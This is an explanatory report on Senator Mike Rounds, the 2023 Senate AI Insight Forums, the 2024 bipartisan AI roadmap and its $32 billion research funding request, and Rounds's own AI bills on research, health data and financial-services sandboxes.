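# Senator Mike Rounds, the AI Insight Forums and the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap

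## Who is Mike Rounds, and how did the AI Insight Forums work?

Mike Rounds is a Republican senator from South Dakota. In the autumn of 2023 he and three colleagues held the AI Insight Forums, nine private discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Senate with company heads, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. The colleagues were Chuck Schumer of New York, who then led the Senate's Democratic majority, Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In May 2024 they published a 31-page roadmap of suggestions for the Senate committees that write legislation.

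Rounds came to AI largely through his work on defence. He had been the top Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel since its creation in 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. He became its chairman again for the Congress of 2025 and 2026, according to his office's *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*. For the same Congress he gained a seat on Appropriations, which writes the spending bills, and also sat on Armed Services, Banking, Intelligence and Indian Affairs, according to his office's *Rounds Announces Committee Memberships for 119th Congress*. In 2023 he also became co-chair, with Heinrich, of the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of senators interested in the subject. He replaced Rob Portman of Ohio, who had founded the caucus with Heinrich in 2019 and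 had since retired.

### A group outside the committees

Schumer promised bipartisan AI legislation in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by mid-May he had recruited the other three. They first met in his office on 17 May, the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress under oath to regulate AI. After that they talked almost every week. A year earlier, Schumer and Young had steered the CHIPS and Science Act, a large package of support for American chipmaking, through a divided Congress. Bloomberg Government reported that Schumer wanted to repeat that success with AI.

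The Senate normally leaves the early work on a bill to the committee with authority over its subject, known as the committee of jurisdiction. That committee hears witnesses, usually in public, then drafts and amends the text. AI fits this arrangement badly because it falls under so many committees, and the four senators gave this as a reason for working alongside them. In a speech on 21 June 2023, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer also argued that hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, each on a different issue, would not produce the right policies before the technology had moved on. He wanted experts with opposing views to debate one another while senators listened.

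His plan left bills with the committees, which he said "must continue to be the key drivers" of AI policy. The working group could therefore educate senators and look for agreement, but it could not advance a bill. On the day of the first forum, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee with its own AI plans, told Communications Daily that the forum was "not designed to produce legislation" and that his subcommittee would do that (*Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*, 2023).

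### Three briefings and nine forums

The group began in the summer of 2023 with three briefings for senators. The last was the first classified briefing for all senators that dealt only with AI. The nine forums followed on six days between September and December. The dates and names in the table come from the roadmap's appendix.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Some of the participants |
|---|---|---|
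| 13 September | Inaugural forum | Elon Musk (Tesla, X), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elizabeth Shuler (AFL-CIO, the union federation) |
| 24 October | Innovation | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute), Derrick Johnson (NAACP) |
| 1 November | Workforce | Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Bonnie Castillo (National Nurses United), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University) |
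| 1 November | High-impact uses | Arvind Narayanan (Princeton), Hoan Ton-That (Clearview AI), Lisa Rice (National Fair Housing Alliance) |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | Jocelyn Benson (Michigan's secretary of state), Neil Potts (Facebook) |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | Mark Surman (Mozilla), Bernard Kim (Match Group) |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | Cynthia Rudin (Duke), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland (SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union) |
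| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Malo Bourgon (MIRI), Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| 6 December | National security | Alex Karp (Palantir), Eric Schmidt (Special Competitive Studies Project), Patrick Toomey (ACLU) |

Griffiths, at the workforce forum, came from Rounds's home state: she is president of Dakota State University.

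The four senators moderated the forums. They invited all their colleagues and the relevant staff but excluded the press and the public. Axios (2023), citing a copy of the schedule, reported that other senators could not speak or ask questions at the first forum. Later sessions were shorter. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) for the sixth forum, Schumer said it would have two one-hour parts. He and Young would lead the first, on privacy, and Heinrich and Rounds would lead the second. No transcript of the discussions was published, but Schumer's office posted participants' written statements in collections such as *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

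More than 60 senators came to the first forum, by Schumer's count, but attendance then fell. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record kept for the website Tech Policy Press, lists eleven senators besides the hosts for the two forums of 8 November, five for 29 November, two for the risk forum and five for the national security forum. Only one of them, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was a Republican. Staff interest seems to have held up better. Mike Capps, founder of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that he saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes, and that the senators' questions were better informed than he had expected.

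### The first forum

On 13 September each guest could talk for three minutes on any subject. Schumer and Rounds then chaired a discussion. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) pieced it together from attendees' accounts in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised the possibility that AI could threaten human existence. Zuckerberg discussed whether companies should release their models openly. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic present, tried to draw attention to harms that AI was already causing. The leaders of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also attended. According to another guest, Schmidt suggested $32 billion of public money for AI, a figure that the roadmap later adopted.

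Schumer's main takeaway from the day was that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The question was so broad that saying yes committed nobody to much. The guests split on licensing, under which a company would need official permission to offer certain AI systems. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the idea, which Microsoft had endorsed. Schumer told Roll Call, in *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023), that no consensus on method had emerged. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was harsher, saying that technology executives favour regulation in general but balk at each specific proposal. When the AI Working Group summarised the forum eight months later, it wrote that all attendees saw an important role for government in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails", a softer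 proposition than the one Schumer says he put to them.

### The forum on AI risks

Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will be disastrous for humanity. The participants then discussed risks for an hour and remedies for another hour.

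The guests held opposing views on the dangers of advanced AI. Russell and Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Ng and Casado, who both invest in AI companies, had publicly played down such dangers. Bourgon told Miller that his own estimate of the risk was in the double digits, and that any number in that range was unacceptably high. Russell rejected the question, saying that the outcome depends on what people decide and so should not be forecast like the weather. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, likened the risk to other hypothetical and unproven ones, such as physicists making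 a black hole in a particle accelerator.

Russell also said that a number of participants answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. He named nobody to Miller, so we can't tell whether he meant Ng or Casado, and his is the account of one participant with a strong view of his own. But it fits with what Schumer told Axios in *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), that some people were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. Participants also disagreed about priorities. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, recalled many of them arguing that work on present harms such as discrimination and disinformation would also help to prevent larger ones. The official summary reports the range of opinion fairly, but without names or numbers. The only agreement it records is that the subject needs more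 research, including standard baselines for assessing risk.

### The forum on national security

That same afternoon, 21 people discussed defence and intelligence. In opening remarks of about 450 words, Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. He put his first questions to Schmidt, who called for more government money to develop military AI, as did most of the industry guests. Companies also asked the Pentagon to become a better customer. Karp, whose company, Palantir, sells software to the military, told Axios that AI should get one percent of the Pentagon's budget.

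Some guests objected. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical engineers, argued that spending billions of taxpayers' dollars called for strict oversight, and that people rather than machines should take part in every security decision. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice warned in written statements that federal AI safeguards already exempted much of the work of defence and intelligence agencies. The AI Working Group left these objections out of its official summary, which reported that participants agreed on "robust investments" and did not mention oversight or civil liberties.

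### Closed doors and the guest list

Complaints about the process began before the first forum met. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended it and objected that the press was shut out and the senators had to sit in silence. She told reporters that the executives sat at a big round table "all by themselves" while senators "ask no questions" (Axios, 2023). She called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Hawley stayed away from what he called a giant cocktail party for big technology companies. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the exercise to tackling alcohol problems by meeting beer distributors, Communications Daily reported in *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). The majority leader's process competed with bills these critics were promoting, Warren with Graham and Hawley with Blumenthal, which explains some of their hostility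 but does not make their complaints wrong.

The organisers said they closed the forums so that guests would speak more freely. On the eve of the first forum, Rounds said some guests might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors, MeriTalk reported. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said much the same afterwards. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, generally preferred open meetings but thought an informal private one was "not a bad step". Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open, but all nine were closed.

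It is hard to test whether privacy made participants more candid. Many repeated their arguments to reporters within days, which suggests that they did not need it, but those who needed it most would have said nothing outside the forums. There is some evidence that the looser format changed who got heard. Several people told Miller that Ton-That, of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, took up a notable share of the time at the forum on high-impact uses, partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing. Dominique Harrison, who wanted to say more about discrimination in lending, found no time to raise her hand again.

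Schumer called the guests a "balanced and diverse group", while Rounds said the organisers were aiming for breadth and that the list would "never be perfect". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit critical of the industry, put the combined wealth of the first forum's guests at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. Readers can check these descriptions against the roadmap's appendix, which has 174 entries for 169 people because five attended twice. The count below sorts them by the affiliation beside each name.

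| Affiliation | First forum | All nine forums |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including investors, consultancies and law firms | 16 | 67 |
| Trade associations | 3 | 8 |
| Unions | 3 | 15 |
| Universities | 1 | 20 |
| Advocacy groups, think tanks, other nonprofits and professional bodies | 8 | 53 |
| Officials, former officials and others | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 169 |

Former posts count the same as current ones, so Bill Gates is listed under Microsoft. Think tanks count as nonprofits, even those housed at universities. The Special Competitive Studies Project also counts as a nonprofit, although Schmidt chairs it. Moving him and its chief executive to the company row would add two people to that row. The first forum's list has 31 names, more than the 22 invited guests, probably because Schumer had asked guests who left at midday to send a senior deputy.

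Across the series, companies and their trade associations supplied 44 percent of the participants, and unions and nonprofits together supplied 40 percent. That is a reasonable balance of seats, though not necessarily of speaking time. The balance varied a good deal between forums. Industry held about a quarter of the places at the privacy and workforce forums, and five of the fifteen guests at the workforce forum led or represented unions. Industry held just under half the places at the national security forum, but eight of the other eleven guests were former officials, retired officers or people from security think tanks, which left the ACLU, the Brennan Center and Biggs as the likely sceptics. Industry's share was highest, at 61 percent, at the first forum, which was the only one most senators attended.

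## What does the roadmap recommend, and what became of its $32 billion request?

The roadmap has no legal force. The four senators who wrote it mostly "encourage" the relevant committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" legislation, and they set no deadlines. Rumman Chowdhury, a guest at the first forum who was by then a US science envoy, called it "a guidance document" in Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. Schumer intended it as guidance and ruled out one large AI bill, according to Michigan Public's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024). A committee chair could therefore ignore any of it, although Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule and could give the bills he favoured a better chance of a vote.

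### Firm support and requests for study

The roadmap's eight policy areas match the subjects of the second through ninth forums. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group committed itself much more firmly in some areas than in others.

| Policy area | What the senators supported | What they asked committees to study |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | $32 billion a year; the CREATE AI Act, which would set up shared computing for researchers | Whether startups need help from new legislation |
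| Workforce | A bill to measure how automation affects jobs | How to respond if general-purpose AI displaces workers |
| High-impact uses | Applying existing consumer and civil-rights law to AI; legislation against AI-generated child abuse images | Whether some systems must explain their decisions; whether to ban social scoring |
| Elections and democracy | Watermarks and other marks of origin on AI-generated election content | No separate study |
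| Privacy and liability | A comprehensive federal data privacy law | Whether developers, deployers or users need new liability standards |
| Transparency and copyright | No specific bill | Disclosure rules, training data, protection of a person's voice and likeness |
| AI risks | Detailed testing by companies | Which capabilities should trigger rules, and when to require testing |
| National security | Long-term monitoring of adversaries' AI; more AI specialists in the military | AGI, export controls, classification of powerful systems |

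The roadmap endorses new regulation most clearly in its call for a federal privacy law. The senators wanted it to cover how much data companies collect, how they secure it, what rights and choices consumers have, and what data brokers may do. They did not say whether it should override state privacy laws or let individuals sue.

### The passages on advanced AI

For the most capable systems, the senators asked mainly for frameworks, meaning criteria that Congress could later write into law. They first addressed which systems to regulate. Some experts at the forums had proposed deciding by size, such as the computation that goes into a model or its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), and others had proposed deciding by use. The senators preferred a capabilities-based risk regime, in which the rules depend on what a system can do.

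Each approach has a weakness. Size is easy to measure, but a smaller, better-designed model can outperform a larger one. Rules based on use suit a hiring tool but not a general-purpose model, which has no single use. Capability is closer to the danger, but regulators need reliable tests for it. The senators conceded that tests might fall short and suggested "proxy metrics" for the interim, without naming any. Computing power would be an obvious candidate, and using it could bring back a size threshold.

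The roadmap recommends that committees work out when to require pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or faults before its release, but it does not call for a requirement itself. In the meantime, it encourages companies to test their systems and hold back any that cannot meet industry standards. Those standards were still immature, and the same chapter recommends that committees support the development of auditing standards and testing methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

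The roadmap covers AGI under national security rather than AI risks. The senators noted that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI is or when a system would qualify. They asked committees to define it with expert help, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then base policy on that analysis. This order is sensible, but it delays policy until there is a definition, which specialists had failed to settle. The roadmap's introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", and the AGI passage is the part of the recommendations that comes closest to addressing them.

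The senators also wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" to place export controls on powerful AI systems. The Commerce Department already had authority to control exports of hardware and software, including semiconductors. The senators asked committees to look into security mechanisms built into high-end AI chips.

The senators' most drastic idea was to classify some AI systems as secret. Committees would work out when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The senators pointed to Restricted Data, the Energy Department's category for nuclear weapons information, as a possible template. The analogy is awkward because private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them, so classifying one could take a commercial product off the market. If the developer planned to let people download the model, the government would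 also have to act before release, since the copies couldn't be recalled.

### Where the $32 billion came from

Research gets more attention than any other subject in the roadmap, as the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) pointed out. The first recommendation is to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. The figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which issued its final report in 2021. A 2018 defence bill created the commission, according to The Washington Times (2024). Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, reportedly suggested the same sum at the first forum.

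The commission arrived at the figure by doubling. In NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), it started from the roughly $1 billion that the government spent on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, and urged Congress to double the amount annually. The schedule in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* starts at $2 billion in fiscal 2022, then goes to $4 billion, $8 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. (A federal fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.)

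The $32 billion figure comes from doubling $1 billion five times, rather than from adding up the costs of a list of projects. The commission wanted fast growth because professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry, and the supply of trained people was not keeping up with demand. But it called all its sums initial estimates. Peterson (2021) reported that the commission's proposals went well beyond the levels Congress had approved in the National AI Initiative Act, which had only recently become law.

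News reports differed on what the senators wanted. The Associated Press story *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) described at least $32 billion "over the next three years". Spread evenly, that would be about $10.7 billion a year, a third of the roadmap's annual figure. The commission's schedule for fiscal 2024 to 2026 adds up to $56 billion, and the roadmap's "per year" implies another $32 billion every year after that. The Associated Press version probably compresses the timetable, in which annual spending reaches $32 billion in the third year. Michigan Public's "$32 billion by 2026" fits the schedule better but leaves out that the amount would recur.

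The funding schedule was already well behind when the roadmap came out in May 2024, more than halfway through fiscal 2024. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) put spending on non-defence AI research at about $3 billion in fiscal 2023. To reach $32 billion in 2026, Congress would have had to more than triple spending in each of the next two years.

### Emergency money and a separate sum for defence

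The senators proposed to catch up with an emergency appropriation, which is money that Congress provides outside the regular yearly budget process and its spending limits. Ambrose explained that budget caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025 made a large increase very difficult through the regular process. The CHIPS and Science Act had given the semiconductor industry similar funding. The roadmap asked the Appropriations Committee to work with other committees on emergency appropriations language that would fill the gap between current spending and the commission's level, a gap of about $29 billion a year. Schumer was less precise at the press conference. Fortune (2024) reported that he called the whole $32 billion "surge emergency funding to cement America's dominance in AI".

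Much of the roadmap's priority list is research: a programme across the main science agencies, new methods for designing and making AI chips, prize-style "grand challenges", and shared computing for academics. The senators also wanted money for AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including at its new AI Safety Institute. Some of the money would have gone to programmes that the CHIPS and Science Act had authorised but Congress had not fully funded.

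Other items have little to do with AI research, including NIST's backlog of building maintenance, new computer systems for the bureau that enforces export controls, and election security grants. The commission had proposed $32 billion for AI research and development alone. The senators' target covers "AI innovation", a broader category, which makes it easier to reach and harder to check.

Defence spending was to come on top of the $32 billion. The senators listed tools for evaluating models at the agency that looks after nuclear weapons, work on AI-assisted chemical and biological threats, more money for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, trustworthy software for autonomous military platforms, and supercomputers within the Defense Department. The roadmap gives no figure for defence, but Schumer told reporters it would be "probably about as large as the non-defense" money, which suggests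 a total of about $64 billion a year. The commission had recommended $8 billion for the Defense Department's AI research, a quarter of Schumer's figure, though his would also have covered deploying systems.

### Rounds's case for the money

Rounds defended the spending, telling the Associated Press that it "will pay dividends for the taxpayers of this country long term". He said, for example, that AI could help to cure some cancers and chronic illnesses, and that better weapons systems could help the country avoid a war.

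He also cited competition with China. "China now spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development," he said, adding that the Chinese were "in a hurry", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost*. The report gives no source for the comparison and doesn't make clear whether he meant spending by governments or by whole economies. It can't be right for whole economies, because private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, and ten times that would be more than a trillion dollars. If he meant civilian government research, the comparison implies that China spends about $30 billion a year, close to the roadmap's own target. That reading is more plausible, but the remark is too vague to support his argument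 much.

### What the government spent

The surge never appeared in the official figures. The best of these come from the government's Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which collects AI research budgets from federal agencies. The table uses NITRD (2026). Its third column adds projects mainly about AI to the AI portion of projects in other fields, such as robotics and data analysis. The fourth leaves out the Defense Department and DARPA.

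| Fiscal year | NSCAI schedule, non-defence | All AI research | Without Defense Department and DARPA | Share of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $8 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.1 billion | 39% |
| 2025, estimate | $16 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.3 billion | 21% |
| 2026, president's request | $32 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.2 billion | 7% |

Non-defence spending grew by about 7 percent between 2024 and 2025, when the schedule called for it to double. The 2026 row shows what President Trump requested, not what Congress provided. Actual spending was probably higher, because Congress gave more than the request to all five agencies that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* examined. But even if Congress had kept non-defence AI research at its 2025 level, spending would have reached only about a tenth of $32 billion.

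The categories don't match neatly, for several reasons:

- An earlier NITRD web page describes its AI totals as "nondefense", although its list of agencies includes Defense Department offices. In the request for fiscal 2025, DARPA and the rest of the department accounted for $547 million of the core AI money, by Federal Budget IQ's breakdown. CSIS's figure of roughly $3.3 billion for 2025 matches the total of that request, with defence included. The later estimate without defence happens to come out at nearly the same amount.
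- Much depends on how agencies count AI work within other projects. The National Institutes of Health alone reported $980 million of it in 2024. If only projects that are mainly about AI count, non-defence spending was about $1.6 billion in both 2024 and 2025.
- The fourth column still includes the nuclear weapons agency, which the senators treated as defence. Removing it would lower each year's total by less than $0.1 billion.
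- The research figures leave out some of what the senators called innovation, such as election grants and building repairs.

Federal funding fell short of the target whichever research category is used. All federal research on computing, networking and software, including military work, came to $11.6 billion in 2025, less than the $16 billion the commission wanted for non-defence AI alone.

Emergency money can also be lost after Congress approves it. For fiscal 2025, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) $234 million in emergency funding for research facilities and equipment. President Trump decided that the money was not for emergency needs and cancelled it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. An AI package funded the same way would have faced the same risk.

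Some smaller sums reached programmes of the kind the senators wanted. A July 2025 law set aside $150 million for an Energy Department "science cloud" that would give researchers AI computing, according to Almeida's *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push* (2026). NIST received $56 million for AI work in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for $73 million for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Most of the increase would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the AI Safety Institute and evaluates the most advanced AI models. That would raise the centre's budget to $27 million, which implies about $11 million in 2026.

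The White House has promised a larger sum for AI in science, $5 billion, but Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that the money would come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, and the administration has asked for $4.8 billion less for the NSF than Congress provided for 2026. This is nearly the opposite of the roadmap's plan to increase funding for both AI and the science agencies. Rounds is one of many members of the Appropriations Committee, and these totals don't show what he sought there.

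### Would the money have entrenched large companies?

Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and attended the first forum, said the roadmap focused "almost solely on the type of investment needed to bolster Big Tech". Large firms could have gained in several ways. The senators wanted to spend public money on designing high-end chips, expand partnerships between government and business, and speed up federal purchases of AI that met testing standards. Companies with the most computing power are also well placed to use published research and hire the people who produced it. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, welcomed the roadmap's focus on innovation.

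Supporters of public research reply that without it large firms would dominate the field anyway. The commission worried in 2021 that only the largest companies and countries could afford AI breakthroughs, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Its proposals included a national research infrastructure of cloud computing, test facilities and open training data, which would "broaden access to AI" (quoted in HSToday). The roadmap's version is the National AI Research Resource, which the CREATE AI Act would authorise. The senators wanted researchers in all 50 states to be able to use it. CSIS adds that companies underinvest in research whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves, such as work on privacy, cybersecurity and understanding how AI systems reach their outputs.

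This is a good defence of shared computing and safety research. It is a much weaker defence of chip development or federal purchasing, where established companies would be natural recipients. The balance between these two groups would have decided who gained most, but the senators attached no amounts to individual items. The commission did, proposing $30 million a year for the research resource, less than a thousandth of the $32 billion. That starting sum would presumably have grown, but wider access could still have been a very small part of the programme. Public computing also needs chips or cloud servers, which few companies supply on a large scale, so even the most egalitarian item on the list would have sent some money to the industry's leaders.

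## What does Rounds himself want from AI policy?

Rounds wants the United States to develop and use AI faster than its rivals, above all in defence and medicine. His main AI bills promote the technology through research, data, payments and room to experiment, and none of them would limit what a developer may build or release. But in October 2026, he and a Democratic colleague asked the White House for federal safety standards and independent testing of advanced models.

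### How Congress should legislate

Rounds went into the first forum, on 13 September 2023, without committing himself to regulation. According to prepared remarks that Fox News obtained, he told the guests that the role Congress should play was "a matter of debate", as were the method and the timing. Fox's summary, which went slightly beyond the remarks it quoted, was that he considered it an open question whether government should regulate AI at all. He also warned against "simple solutions to complex problems".

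In December, after the last two forums, he told reporters that the group was considering "five or six" bills but declined to name any, Axios reported. He thought committees would be less willing to take up the bills if the four senators claimed "pride of ownership" at the start. He preferred to hand over the ideas first and take some credit later.

In late February 2024, while the group was still writing the roadmap, Rounds said that it would lay out areas of interest and that the group was "not so much telling everybody what to do", according to Axios (2024). He also hoped it would show where committees could combine their work, and gave health care and finance as an example. The roadmap's many requests to "consider" and "explore" were therefore at least partly deliberate.

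Rounds expected Congress to address AI through many bills rather than one large law. In September 2024 he predicted that Congress would put AI provisions into "almost every single piece of legislation" it passed, MeriTalk reported. With little time left that year, he expected senators to attach their AI bills to measures that had to pass, such as the annual defence bill. He wanted both parties to support the provisions so that they would last.

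Rounds sided with the Republican majority on 98.3 percent of 922 votes in the 2025–2026 Congress, according to Votewiser's *Mike Rounds SD Republican Senator*, a profile built on congressional data. On AI, though, he has repeatedly worked with Democrats, most often Heinrich.

### China, the military and medicine

Competition with other countries is Rounds's main argument against heavy regulation. In December 2023, as the European Union was about to finish its AI Act, reporters asked whether the United States was falling behind. Rounds said he was not concerned. If the Europeans treated the law as a regulatory exercise, he said, "they will chase AI development to the United States". He did not want American rules to drive development to the country's adversaries in the same way.

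The argument depends on developers moving to wherever the rules are lightest. That is plausible for some research and investment, but less so for sales, because the EU's law also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in Europe. The argument is also little help in choosing between particular rules, since a company might relocate to avoid needing a licence but is unlikely to do so to avoid a modest reporting duty. Rounds used the same rivalry to argue for the roadmap's $32 billion.

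Rounds told the first forum that AI would be "one of the main tools of the modern warfighter" and that American forces should have every advantage it could bring. He compared the moment to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and asked whether the project would have happened if the United States had not let Albert Einstein and other foreign scientists settle there. The comparison is therefore partly an argument for attracting talent, as well as for government money.

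Three months later he said that the AI provisions in that year's defence bill were "not going to be enough" and that Congress would have to make AI part of the focus every year. His view had changed little by November 2026, when he spoke on an AI panel at the Halifax International Security Forum, a yearly defence conference in Canada. He wrote in a post on 21 November, which Votewiser reproduces, that it was "critical that we remain ahead of our adversaries" in putting AI to use.

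Medicine is the civilian use of AI that Rounds raises most, and it was part of his case for the roadmap's spending. In July 2026 he said that more biological data "could unlock cures" for Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and several cancers. Several of his bills are meant to supply that data or to pay for medical AI once it exists.

### His bills

The table lists the AI bills that best show his priorities.

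| Bill | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (2023), with Heinrich and Young | Formally establish the National AI Research Resource for shared computing | It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| GUIDE AI Act (2024) | Create a central exchange for biomedical data through the National Institutes of Health and the research resource | Rounds put it forward as an amendment to the annual defence bill |
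| Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act (2024) | Require reports on how financial agencies use and regulate AI | Rounds put it forward as an amendment to the annual defence bill |
| Consumers LEARN AI Act (2024) | Set a national AI literacy strategy, with guidance on particular uses and a media campaign | It lapsed in January 2025 |
| Military depot pilot (2024) | Have the Pentagon test AI software for running depots, shipyards and factories | The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2025 included it |
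| Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act (2024) | Let financial firms test AI projects under their regulators' supervision | Rounds reintroduced it in July 2025; it is not law |
| Health Tech Investment Act (2025) | Secure Medicare payment for some services that rely on algorithms | It was still at the "introduced" stage in June 2026 |
| Homestake AI Act (2026) | Collect and sequence biological samples for AI-assisted research | Rounds introduced it in July 2026; it is not law |

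The CREATE AI Act is the only one of these bills that the roadmap endorsed by name, as Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) noted. Rounds released the five-bill package in the table on 27 August 2024, three months after the roadmap, and introduced the last two bills in the next Congress. His office's *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package* linked the five bills to the forums. Rounds said that since the forums he had been looking for ways to promote "safe, responsible use" of AI.

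In its summary *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024), the law firm Mintz wrote that the two proposed defence amendments might offer Congress its best, though slim, chance of passing AI legislation that year. The depot pilot was further along because the Senate's drafters had already included it in their text. It was also the most modest of the five, a trial of software within one department.

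### The financial sandbox

The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act is the clearest example of how Rounds would like to regulate. It uses a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that lets firms test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. The 2024 version used that term, while the 2025 version calls the sandboxes "Innovation Labs". A reposted press release, Dakota War College's *Rounds Reintroduces Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*, describes the process:

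1. Seven agencies would each open a lab. They are the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the regulators of national banks, deposit insurance, credit unions and housing finance.
2. A firm that wanted to try an AI project would apply to its primary regulator.
3. The firm would have to show that the project served the public interest, including consumer protection, and that it would improve efficiency or competitiveness. It would also have to show that the project posed no risk to the financial system as a whole.
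4. If the regulator agreed, the firm could run the test in a controlled setting.

Rounds said the labs would "strike a balance between encouraging innovation and maintaining consumer protection". Heinrich, a co-sponsor, argued instead that regulators need to see real uses of AI before they can write good rules. That is probably the stronger case for a sandbox, because an agency that has seen a lending model make mistakes will know better what to require of the next one.

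The tests for entry are the weak point. Almost any project that cuts a bank's costs improves efficiency, and few single experiments could threaten the whole financial system. Most of the protection for customers would therefore depend on how strictly each regulator interpreted "public interest", and the seven agencies could interpret it differently.

The bill's House sponsors include French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Financial Services Committee, and the US Chamber of Commerce supports it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for centres where companies could test AI tools, and Rounds presented his bill as a way to set them up.

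### Medicare and the Homestake mine

The Health Tech Investment Act deals with a narrower obstacle, payment under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The bill would change the Medicare statute to ensure "appropriate payment" for certain algorithm-based services, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Software that analyses medical scans could benefit, for example, because Medicare strongly influences which treatments hospitals can afford to offer. More than a year after Rounds introduced the bill, neither chamber had passed it.

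The Homestake AI Act came out of the American Science Acceleration Project, an initiative by Rounds and Heinrich that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. It was the first bill to draw on comments the senators had gathered for the project, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026). Under the bill, the Energy Department would run a pilot programme to collect organisms from unusual places, including extreme environments and sites at risk of destruction. Researchers would then sequence the organisms' whole genomes and catalogue their metabolites, the small molecules that living things produce. Heinrich said that AI could help to find plants, animals and microbes that "may hold the secret to potential cures".

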